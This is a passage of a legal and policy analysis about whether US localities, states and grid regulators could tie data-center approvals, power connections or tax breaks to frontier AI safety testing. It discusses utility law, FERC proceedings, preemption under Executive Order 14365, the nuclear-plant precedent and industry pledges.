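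Governor Newsom also signed a simpler condition into law on the same day. AB 2469 bars local governments from approving a new or expanded data center until the developer discloses its expected water use, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash*. Unlike the shortcut in SB 887, this rule applies even if the developer wants nothing extra from the state. The legislature could also require the developer to disclose which frontier AI developers will use the site.

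### Would a county ban on untested models be valid?

A county that added a clause about untested models to its data-center ban, as some advocates have suggested, would face most of these problems. The clause would be hard to defend as zoning because it would regulate a product that reaches residents over the internet rather than the use of land in the county.

The best argument for the clause is that home-rule governments have a general power to protect public health and safety. Cambridge, Massachusetts, used that power in 1977 to regulate experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Residents worried about what might escape from laboratories at Harvard and MIT. The city required researchers to follow federal safety guidelines and some local rules, and set up a committee to oversee them. It did not have to prove that an accident was likely before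 it acted. A county could likewise require a developer to have its models independently tested before training or running them at a local data center.

The Cambridge rules covered experiments done in Cambridge, but a county that bans data centers will have few or no frontier models trained within its borders, so a clause modeled on those rules would have almost nothing to regulate. To affect the models its residents use, the county would have to regulate companies elsewhere. A developer would then have to block users in that county or test its models to the county's standard before releasing them anywhere. Under the pork case, a local rule can lawfully affect producers elsewhere, which helps the county a little, but a court might still decide that the burden on national trade was far greater than any benefit to one county.

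The word "untested" is another weakness. Frontier developers already test their models, so a company could say the clause did not apply to it. A court might also find the clause too vague to enforce, because it doesn't specify which dangers a company must test for, who must do the testing, or what result is good enough. The county could fix this by naming the dangers and accepting tests by a federal agency or a qualified independent evaluator. But in California, even a precise clause about catastrophic risks would conflict with SB 53.

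The opponents therefore have the better argument against a clause covering every model that residents can use. A home-rule county outside California could more plausibly defend a rule covering models trained or run in local buildings, so the idea better suits a county that allows data centers than one that bans them. Supporters who still want to pair the clause with a ban should put it in a separate ordinance, so that a lawsuit over AI models does not put the ban at risk.

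## Can grid connection depend on AI safety?

Existing law mostly does not allow grid connection to depend on AI safety. A utility generally has to serve any customer that meets its published terms, and the commission that regulates it can pursue only the goals in its statute. Regulators could probably make a data center disclose what kind of computing it does, who controls it and how fast it can reduce its power use, because each of these affects the grid. They would need a new law to require model testing. Several governments have special rules for connecting computing sites, but none of those rules is known to concern the safety of AI models.

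### Who controls a connection

Four bodies shape a large connection in most of the United States.

| Body | What it does | At Saline Township |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Negotiates the contract, sells the power and builds local equipment | DTE Electric |
| State commission | Approves the terms and price of retail sales | Michigan Public Service Commission |
| Regional grid operator | Runs the high-voltage network and, with the companies that own the lines, plans upgrades | Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) |
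| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales | No direct role in DTE's retail contracts |

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) explains that the agency has exclusive authority over interstate transmission service, including the studies that determine which new lines a large load requires. States decide the terms on which a utility sells power to a data center, which companies may sell it, and where the data center is built.

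A state commission is a more natural place than FERC for an AI safety condition because it regulates the sale of electricity to the data center itself. FERC mostly deals with the utility, which requests transmission service on the data center's behalf. At Saline, a federal safety condition would have to pass from MISO to DTE, then to Oracle's subsidiary, and then to OpenAI.

This arrangement has exceptions. City-owned utilities and cooperatives usually answer to their own boards on rates. Most of Texas has a separate grid largely outside FERC's authority, so the legislature could set terms for both the sale of power and the high-voltage connection.

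### What happened to the federal proceeding

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads. He asked for a final decision by April 30, 2026, according to ACEG's *FERC Docket Tracker* (2026). FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments and, on June 18, ordered each of the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. It did not write a national rule. The order fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026), although the Department of Energy (2026) applauded it.

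The orders cover how grid operators study large loads, who pays for new lines, how to treat data centers with their own power plants, and what service to offer customers willing to reduce their power use. None of these topics concerns what the computers do. FERC presented the orders as a way to deliver power quickly, partly for the sake of "leading the global race on artificial intelligence", so it is unlikely to welcome a condition that could slow developers down.

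Grid operators could ask for up to 90 more days to respond (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions*, 2026). PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., asked for extra time. The major operators filed their proposals on November 16, 2026. PJM wants to study new large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). FERC must now decide whether to accept the proposals. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said in June that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

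AI safety advocates can learn more about their chances from FERC's ruling on a separate PJM plan. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 of them. To prepare for shortages, PJM proposed that it could cut power to new large customers that had not brought their own supply. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9. It thought the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). The commissioners noted that federal law leaves retail sales to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A plan to cut off developers that refuse model testing would be much harder to defend, because PJM was trying to prevent blackouts, which is its main job.

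It is unclear whether PJM may turn away even a data center that it lacks the power to serve. PJM's independent market monitor filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM had this authority, and FERC denied it, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*. NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026) reports that FERC denied the complaint because of procedural defects but acknowledged that it raised "very important issues".

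FERC accepted one part of PJM's October plan, a definition of large loads and a registry of them, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*. The registry might later record which sites train AI models, if PJM could show that this would help it run the grid. In the June order, FERC also asks PJM to consider operating requirements that continue after a customer connects, and whether to write them into service agreements. But FERC does not intend to disrupt existing deals, so new federal terms would probably not apply to many of the campuses now under construction.

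### Why regulators cannot simply add a safety term

In the early 1970s the NAACP and other groups asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to require equal employment opportunity at the companies it regulated. Federal power law repeatedly refers to the "public interest", and the groups argued that this included ending job discrimination. The Supreme Court disagreed in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). It held that the phrase was "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare" but took its meaning from the purposes of the power and gas statutes, chiefly to ensure plentiful supplies at reasonable prices.

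AI safety is at least as far from that purpose as fair hiring was. The groups wanted the commission to supervise the companies it already regulated, but a model-testing rule would apply to a utility's customer or, at a site like Saline, to that customer's customer.

The Court did let the commission consider discrimination where it affected rates. For example, if a company's discrimination led to expensive lawsuits, the commission could stop the company from passing the cost on to customers. A power regulator could make a similar argument about a risky AI developer. If a government ordered the developer to shut down its models, the utility could lose the revenue it was counting on to pay for new lines. The regulator could require a larger deposit from the developer to cover that risk. This would protect other customers from higher bills, but a developer with enough money could pay the deposit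 and leave its models untested.

The case is about federal statutes, and state laws differ. But state commissions also get their powers from legislatures, and some have very little discretion. In the Saline case, Michigan's commission said it had no authority over where data centers go or what water they use, so it would have difficulty claiming authority over the models they run.

The second obstacle is the rule against undue discrimination, which appears in federal power law and in most state utility laws. A utility may treat customers differently if it has a good reason connected with the service. It can charge a data center a different rate from a bakery because the data center needs a new substation and uses power all night. But suppose two data centers each want 500 megawatts on the same terms, and only one lets outside evaluators test its models. Both put the same strain on the grid,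 so the utility would have no ordinary reason to refuse the one that doesn't allow testing.

The same problem affects milder conditions, such as offering faster connection to developers that accept testing. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) describes FERC's interest in interim service, which would let customers use the grid while the utility builds the upgrades they need. A data center that agrees to use less power at busy times reduces strain on the grid in return for an early connection. Model testing has no such benefit for the grid, so a steel mill could complain if it had to wait longer because a data center had accepted testing.

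Regulators can sometimes single out a type of computing if they have a financial or engineering reason. In 2018 a public utility district in Grant County, Washington, created a higher rate for "evolving industries" after a rush of requests from cryptocurrency miners. The district worried that the miners might go out of business or face new regulation, leaving other customers to pay for equipment built to serve the miners. The miners sued, and the federal courts sided with the district. An AI safety advocate could cite the case to defend a separate rate class for frontier AI sites, but the terms would have to address similar risks to the utility.

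### How other places treat computing loads

Quebec's government-owned utility, Hydro-Québec, has a rule that depends directly on what a customer's computers do. Cryptocurrency miners flooded it with requests in 2018, and the province's energy regulator approved a separate category for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains". The category covers businesses that devote at least 50 kilowatts of installed capacity to mining or maintaining a cryptocurrency for payment. FERC's proposed threshold for treating a customer as a large load is 50 megawatts, a thousand times as high.

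Miners in this category must generally reduce their use when Hydro-Québec asks, for up to 300 hours a year. The utility can refuse an incomplete connection request. If a customer asks for power for another purpose and Hydro-Québec finds it mining within five years of connection, the customer must pay different connection costs. These terms protect the province's winter power supply and keep other customers from paying for lines that miners might abandon.

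A similar rule for AI training would be harder to enforce. Bitcoin miners use specialized machines that an inspector can recognize, but the same AI chips can both train models and answer users' questions. A utility would have to rely on usage records and outside audits.

Québec went much further with a 2023 law that ended Hydro-Québec's duty to serve new requests of five megawatts or more. The law gave the decision to a government minister, who weighs economic, social and environmental benefits as well as the effect on the grid. It does not mention model safety as a goal, but the minister's discretion leaves more room to consider it than an American utility commission has.

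Ireland also restricts data centers, which used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 its energy regulator told the grid companies to consider a project's location, its own power generation and its ability to reduce demand when deciding whether to connect it. Few new projects around Dublin could then connect to the grid. Under a policy adopted in December 2025, new data centers must provide enough generation or storage to match the capacity they request. After a six-year transition, they must also meet at least 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable power from Ireland.

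The Irish policy protects the electricity supply and the country's climate targets. The regulator could include climate targets because Irish law requires public bodies to act consistently with national climate goals as far as practicable. If a legislature gave its power regulator a similar duty to address dangerous AI, the regulator would have a much better basis for requiring model tests.

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their demand for power and land. It lifted the pause in 2022 and made companies compete for limited capacity. In the first round, the government judged projects on energy efficiency and economic contribution, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators or groups. A second round, opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 megawatts, with more available to projects that used new sources of green energy.

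A competition suits AI safety better than an ordinary connection queue because no applicant has a right to win. Singapore could give extra credit to developers that allow outside testing, and a company that refused would have a weaker bid. However, much of the construction that Singapore turned away went to nearby Johor, in Malaysia, and some went to the Indonesian island of Batam. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data-center capacity in Johor in 2021 and more than a gigawatt three years later, including planned sites. Turning developers away still protected Singapore's grid and land, but a safety condition that sent them to Johor would not have made their models safer.

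### Texas and Florida

Texas's SB 6, enacted in 2025, applies mainly to new customers of 75 megawatts or more. A company must disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in the state, which helps the grid operator avoid planning for the same data center twice. It must also describe its backup generators. In an emergency, the grid operator can tell the site to use those generators or reduce its demand. New sites must also have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them if there still isn't enough power. These rules protect the grid's reliability and prevent unnecessary spending on power lines.

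In August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect, covering their ownership, incentives, and use of electricity and water, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Such an audit could easily include which frontier developers will use each site. But conditions can weaken before they take effect. In September the state's utility commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave companies more time to start using power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026).

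Florida's 2026 large-load law, SB 484, is mostly about electricity bills. It directs the state's utility commission to make large customers pay the full cost of serving them, so that households and small businesses don't. The bill as drafted also barred utilities from knowingly serving large customers controlled by a "foreign country of concern", such as China. That ban is a closer precedent for AI safety conditions than the cost rules are, because it would have denied power mainly to protect national security rather than the grid.

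### What a state legislature would have to enact

To make power depend on model testing, a legislature would have to add protection from dangerous AI to the purposes its utility commission may pursue. It would also have to change utilities' duty to serve. The statute could let a utility delay, limit or refuse service to a data center without a safety certificate, and specify that doing so is not undue discrimination.

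A state or federal agency or an approved private evaluator would have to issue the certificate, and the legislature would have to decide which company needs it. The statute could require the utility's customer, which at Saline is Oracle's subsidiary, to show that every frontier developer using a large share of the site has a certificate. Oracle would then have a strong reason to require testing in its contract with OpenAI, because its own power supply would depend on OpenAI having a certificate.

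To avoid a conflict with FERC, the state should attach the condition to the retail sale rather than to the transmission study. It should also limit the condition to new contracts, because a company that had already spent billions of dollars on a campus would probably sue.

Legislatures already give utility commissions detailed instructions about data centers. In August 2026 California's legislature passed SB 886 and AB 2383, which would require the state commission to create special rates for data centers and charge them for the grid upgrades they cause. Applicants would also have to disclose requests for the same data center in other places, according to Pillsbury. Legislators could add the names of the frontier developers to that disclosure with one sentence. But a testing requirement would need a new purpose, a certifying body and penalties, so it would amount to an AI safety law enforced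 through access to power.

### Which AI terms fit

A power regulator would have the best chance of defending a term that helps it run the grid or protect other customers.

| Term | Reason connected with electricity | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to reduce power use | Prevents blackouts during shortages | Very good |
| Disclosure of training or other uses | Training can make a site's demand rise and fall suddenly | Good |
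| Disclosure of owners and main customers | Shows who will pay the bills and who controls a very large load | Good |
| Security of power and cooling controls | Prevents an attacker from switching a large load on or off | Fairly good |
| Protection of model weights | Little or none | Poor |
| Model evaluation or a duty to withhold | Little or none | Poor |

Disclosure would be useful to both grid officials and AI safety officials, but they need different details. A utility planning for sudden changes in demand needs to know that a site will train large models, but not what those models can do. A commission could justify asking Oracle to identify OpenAI as its customer if Oracle's ability to pay for power depended on OpenAI's business, but it would have no obvious reason to ask for the results of a biological-weapons test. The legislature would also have to let the commission share the information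 with an AI safety agency, because utilities often treat customer data as confidential.

Requiring data centers to be ready to cut power would fit easily into grid-connection rules because regulators already require it, but it may do little to stop a dangerous model. When the Texas grid operator tells a data center to switch to its backup generators, the site stops drawing power from the grid, which solves the grid's problem, but the computers keep running. To stop a model, officials would also need authority over the backup power and the computers, and the law would have to let them use it in an AI emergency.

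Poor cybersecurity at data centers can threaten the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at nearly the same time, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards. The grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators had to act to keep voltage from rising too far. An attacker who controlled enough data centers could cause a similar drop deliberately. A regulator could therefore require data centers to protect the systems that control power and cooling, though this would not stop a thief from copying model weights.

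An energy regulator could most easily justify testing whether a model could help someone attack the power system, because keeping the grid secure is part of the regulator's work. But someone could use a model trained in another state to attack the same grid, and refusing power to one data center would not prevent that. The regulator would have to explain why this customer should take a test that the makers of equally dangerous models could avoid. Tests for biological weapons or loss of human control would be even harder to justify.

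A data center can also avoid conditions on grid power by generating its own. A site that never connects doesn't need a utility's approval, although it still needs permits for its generators. Many sites want the grid at least as a backup, and regulators are making it harder for those sites to avoid paying for it. According to the National Law Review, FERC accepted a 50-megawatt threshold in PJM, replacing a rule that set no limit on how much self-supplied load could count toward lower transmission charges. This gives regulators some leverage, but only over sites that stay connected to the grid.

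## Can federal law override a state's conditions?

Congress could override most state AI safety conditions, but as of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces state AI laws in general. President Trump signed an executive order against such laws in December 2025. The order can lead to lawsuits and withheld grants, but it cannot cancel a state statute. Its exception for state rules on data-center infrastructure protects states less than it first appears to.

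### Why an order is weaker than a statute

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute. It can also regulate a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left no room for state regulation. Even if Congress does neither, federal law preempts a state law when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

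Each kind of preemption depends on a law Congress enacted. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it binds a state only if a statute gives the president or an agency the power to bind states. If Virginia required an outside audit in exchange for its sales-tax exemption, a developer would still have to undergo the audit, pay the tax, or persuade a court to block the requirement, despite Trump's order.

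### What the order tells officials to do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light national regulation. The suggested grounds include interference with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) has made that argument harder to win.

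The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A safety condition that requires developers to publish a safety framework could therefore end up on the list.

States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that have not passed such laws or that promise not to enforce them while receiving the money. Like the states, the federal government would be attaching conditions to a benefit. But an agency needs authority from Congress to add a grant condition, and under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the condition must relate to the purpose of the money. A state could argue that rural broadband has little to do with model audits. The order addresses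 this objection in advance by requiring the Commerce Department to explain how inconsistent AI rules threaten broadband projects.

### The exception for data centers

The exception appears in the order's section on legislation, which required two presidential advisers to draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The proposal could not cover otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, the state's own purchase and use of AI, or "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms".

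The law firm Moore & Van Allen described these areas as exempt from the order's preemption effort. The exemption in the text is narrower, because it limits only what the advisers may recommend. The task force can still sue a state over a data-center law, the Commerce Department can list that law as onerous, and Congress can ignore the recommendation.

The permitting language narrows the exception further. It seems to let the advisers propose faster permits for large construction projects in general, even if this overrides state rules on data centers. If Congress limited the conditions officials could attach to any large project, it could eliminate AI safety conditions along with those on noise and water.

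The order does not define "data center infrastructure". Rules about guards or backup power clearly qualify, and a duty to name the site's users probably does. It is less clear whether a model-testing requirement qualifies. A state could argue that its test concerns infrastructure because the test covers only models trained on computers the state subsidized. The administration could reply that the test examines the model, which would be just as dangerous if the developer had trained it elsewhere.

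The administration would have the better argument. Courts usually consider what a law does, regardless of where it appears in the state code. The Supreme Court treated Wisconsin's purchasing policy as labor regulation even though the state was only deciding whom to buy from. A term covering models that pass through a subsidized site would look somewhat more like an infrastructure rule than a term covering the whole company would, but neither clearly falls within the exception.

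The exception for state purchasing is more useful if a state buys AI services, because the state could put safety terms in those contracts. The exception would not help with a tax break, since a state that grants one is not buying anything.

### Lawsuits so far

The administration's main lawsuit against a state AI law tested very little. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the only state law the order singled out, aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on April 24. The department's move was apparently the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to the law firm Proskauer.

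The Justice Department argued that the Colorado AI Act violated the Constitution's equal-protection guarantee by requiring some kinds of discrimination and permitting others. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states. The department's press statement did not mention the task force. The Commerce Department had not yet published its list, which was due on March 11. An equal-protection argument would be of little use against a requirement to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

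Colorado replaced the law on May 14, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuit may have contributed to the replacement, though legislators were already trying to amend the law. A state considering a safety condition should expect similar pressure, even if the federal government's legal case is weak.

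The Federal Trade Commission has also claimed that federal law limits state AI rules. In July it sought comments on a proposed policy statement that federal regulation would preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. An agency uses a policy statement to tell companies how it interprets the law, but the statement doesn't bind a court.

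The administration is also willing to defend individual data centers. *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the administration asked a federal judge to let it join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI over a data center in South Memphis, arguing that the site was critical to the military. It could make the same argument if a state threatened to revoke a site's approval over a safety condition.

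### How California stopped new nuclear plants

A case about nuclear power is the best guide to what might happen if Congress did regulate AI safety. Reactors produce used fuel that stays radioactive for thousands of years, and in the 1970s the United States had no permanent place to put it. Power companies kept it in pools of water beside the reactors, which might have to shut down if the pools filled up.

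In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that a method existed for permanently disposing of nuclear waste and that the federal government had approved it. Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 left nuclear safety to the federal government and that California was interfering.

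The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It agreed with the utilities that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, and said that a ban based on safety would have been invalid. But Congress had let the states decide whether they needed more power plants, what kind to allow, where to put them and what customers should pay. California said its concern was economic, because without a way to dispose of waste, a new plant might become very expensive or have to close.

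The utilities doubted that California's real reason was economic. The statute did not require anyone to consider what disposal would cost, and it grew out of a campaign for a ballot measure that was openly about safety. The Court still accepted California's "avowed economic purpose", because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons and a search for the true motive is often fruitless. The search was also pointless here, because California could have stopped each plant individually on economic grounds. If states were misusing that power, Congress could take it away.

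It helped that California had not set its own safety standard. The state asked only whether a federally approved method existed and left federal officials to judge its safety. The Court said California could not regulate how companies built or ran a nuclear plant, even for economic reasons.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have gone further and let a state refuse nuclear plants because it feared a meltdown. In his view, Congress had made nuclear power available without forcing any state to accept it, and federal control over safety began only after a state had agreed to a plant.

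### What a state could learn from the case

Suppose Congress gave a federal agency sole authority over the safety of frontier models but left electricity, land use and taxes to the states. New York could probably still pause new data centers to protect electricity customers, and Virginia could probably still end a tax exemption because it costs almost $2 billion a year. The nuclear case suggests that a court would accept those reasons even if some legislators were more worried about AI itself.

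The case would give much less support to a condition that requires model testing. Such a condition regulates the model directly, which is closer to telling a utility how to run its reactor than to deciding whether to allow one. A state could claim a financial reason for the testing, but California's financial reason would not have saved a rule about operating a nuclear plant. The precedent therefore protects a state that refuses data centers better than one that approves them with safety conditions.

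A state could copy California more closely by withholding a tax exemption until a federal body approves a method for evaluating frontier models. It could argue on economic grounds that the federal government might later restrict unsafe models, leaving subsidized data centers idle and electricity customers paying for lines built to serve them. That argument would be weaker than California's, because California's spent-fuel pools were already filling up, while this state would be guessing about future federal policy. Data centers can also switch to other models, so a restriction might not leave them idle. And the state would be denying the exemption to every developer, including those willing to accept testing, until federal officials acted.

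Courts may also reject a state's economic reason for a law if legislators' public statements point to a different motive. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that gave the legislature power to close a nuclear plant, because the legislative record showed that lawmakers were concerned about radiation. The Supreme Court was more forgiving in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), which upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Three of the six justices in the majority argued that courts should not look for hidden motives. A state that cites electricity bills as its reason would have a stronger defense if it had studied them.

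### Where the comparison fails

AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Companies need a federal license to build and run a nuclear plant, but not to train a frontier model. So for now, a state doesn't have to justify its conditions on economic grounds. It can say openly that it wants to protect residents from dangerous models, as California did when it passed SB 53. Trump's June 2026 order inviting developers to submit models for voluntary testing does not change this, because Congress did not enact it.

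The lack of a federal AI statute also leaves states less protected in the future. The Atomic Energy Act expressly preserved state authority over electricity and over matters other than radiation, and the Court relied on those provisions. Congress could write an AI law without such provisions, or ban state conditions outright, and then a state's economic purpose might not matter.

Declaring that a tax break is partly meant to protect people from dangerous AI helps legislators show that model testing serves a public purpose. But if Congress later reserved AI safety for itself, a company would quote that declaration in court to argue that federal law overrides the condition. Legislators could help protect terms with a financial purpose, such as a deposit in case the site closes early, by putting them in a separate section from the testing requirement.

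### What Congress might pass

Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove one such attempt from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws "related to AI development" for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In exchange, it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

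Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is more specific. Broadband Breakfast reports that Section 9(b) would stop states from placing new "substantive obligations" on AI developers covering incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about risks. It would preserve generally applicable laws, state purchasing rules, protections for minors, and rules for companies that deploy or use AI. The table applies the ban to the six safety conditions.

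| Condition in a data-center statute | Likely result under Section 9(b) |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of use | Survives, because it concerns the site and the operator can comply |
| Security standards | Probably survives, because security is not one of the three areas |
| Published safety framework | Probably barred as risk transparency |
| Evaluation access | Unclear, because a court might treat outside testing as auditing |
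| Outside audit | Probably barred |
| Duty to withhold | May survive, because it is not one of the three areas |

It would be strange for a state to lose the power to require an audit but keep the power to require a developer to withhold a model. A company would argue that the stronger requirement obstructs Congress's purpose, and it might win.

A state could answer a challenge under this bill in two ways. It could argue that a condition on a tax break is not an "obligation", since the developer can decline the tax break. A court might accept this for a small benefit but be more skeptical if the developer had to give up hundreds of millions of dollars. The state could also argue that the duty falls on the data-center operator, not the developer. At a site like Saline, it could require Oracle to rent computers only to developers that have passed an audit. That argument would not work at a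 site where Google trains its own models, because the operator and the developer are the same company.

On November 19, Trahan proposed a different approach called "floor preemption", in which the federal law would set a minimum and override only state laws that protect people less. A demanding state audit requirement could then remain in force. But a data-center condition might be hard to compare with a national rule, because it could be stricter but cover only the few developers that use subsidized sites. The bill would need to specify who makes that comparison.

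Other proposals would affect the approvals themselves. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* urges Congress to keep data-center permits under state and local control and to bar the president from overriding zoning in an emergency. This would block the Institute for Progress's idea of using the Defense Production Act to override local zoning. According to King & Spalding, Senator Warner's data-center bill, S.5054, would let states collect the disclosures it requires, ask companies for related information and fine those that fail to report.

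### The Congress that convenes in January 2027

Bills not passed by early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws less likely and gives Trahan's approach a better chance. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect differences between state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible.

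In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). They may not be willing to give up their own powers in exchange for a federal law.

Trump can veto any bill until his term ends in January 2029, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. He wants to limit state laws, while Trahan wants to preserve the stronger ones. They could compromise on a law that requires federal audits and stops states from requiring their own. If Trump and Congress cannot agree, states will keep their current powers, and those that adopt safety conditions will mainly risk federal lawsuits and lost grants.

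## How would industry respond?

Companies would probably accept a clearly worded safety condition that costs little to meet if the site gets them power months sooner than they could get it elsewhere. They would fight a condition that let a state hold back a model. They could easily avoid one attached only to a tax break by building elsewhere, because most other states offer a similar break. In return for data-center approvals, companies have so far made offers on electricity, water, jobs and local taxes, but none appears to have offered a state anything on model safety.

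### Who would gain and who would lose

| Group | What it gains from an approval | What a safety condition could cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More computing power, soon | Money, time, and some control over when it releases a model |
| Cloud company | A site for a very large customer | The customer, if a rival has sites without the condition |
| Data-center operator | A long lease that lenders will finance | Some possible tenants, and a repaid benefit if a tenant breaks the rules |
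| Utility | Decades of large power sales | Revenue, if the company leaves or an official cuts off the site |
| Building unions | Years of construction work | Jobs, if the condition delays the project or moves it |

At a site like Saline Township, most of the conditions would be ones that only OpenAI could meet, but Oracle or Related Digital might lose the benefit if OpenAI failed to meet them. The investors behind the $16 billion project would want protection from that risk, such as a guarantee from OpenAI or a higher interest rate.

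Frontier developers would react in different ways. A company that already lets outsiders test its models would lose little by promising to continue, and it might welcome a rule that made its rivals do the same. But a condition at one data center would bind only the developers that use it, so it would do little to reassure a company that fears falling behind its rivals.

Utilities would probably resist any condition that let a safety agency interrupt a data center's service, or would ask for a large deposit before accepting it, because they could lose the customer after building power lines for it. They have little reason to care whether anyone tests the models.

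Building unions also have more to lose from a pause in data-center construction than from a safety audit. In January 2026 Microsoft signed an agreement with North America's Building Trades Unions to expand apprenticeships near its data centers and help the unions identify contractors that could bid for the work. More than 1,300 skilled tradespeople were then building Microsoft data centers in Washington state alone. A state could reduce union opposition by putting labor standards in the same bill as the safety condition.

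### What companies have offered

Microsoft announced that agreement as part of a broader plan. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company promises to pay the full cost of its electricity, replenish more water than it uses, create jobs for residents, pay its full local property taxes, and fund AI training and nonprofits. The tax promise was a change, since Microsoft had previously accepted tax abatements in Ohio and Iowa, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Pledges Full Power Costs, No Tax Breaks*. The promise doesn't mention state sales-tax exemptions.

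In February Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed by the data centers it develops with partners, and to cover any increase in electricity prices that their demand causes. It promised less for existing data centers where it leases space from others, saying only that it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices.

In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to build, bring or buy new power generation and pay for the equipment that delivers it, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) noted that the pledge included no specific new policies and left much of the work to state and local regulators.

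OpenAI made its most detailed offer on November 5, two days after the midterm elections. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced a "National Community Compact" and policy proposals for lawmakers. The company says the plans were under way before the vote (Moon 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*).

*OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI will pay for its electricity and grid upgrades, give financial guarantees in case it cancels a project, and use less power when demand is high. It will publish construction plans and noise projections before building starts. It will also publish a "local compact" with site-specific terms for each data center and report on progress every year during construction. OpenAI wants lawmakers to make some of these commitments compulsory, including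 that developers pay their own electricity costs.

These pledges address residents' complaints, and few residents have asked for model audits. But some of OpenAI's promises could help a government that wanted a safety condition. The company said it would stop asking local officials to sign broad non-disclosure agreements, and a local compact would be a natural place to state whether a site trains models or only runs them. However, OpenAI will still seek confidentiality for "competitively sensitive information", and it could classify its training plans that way.

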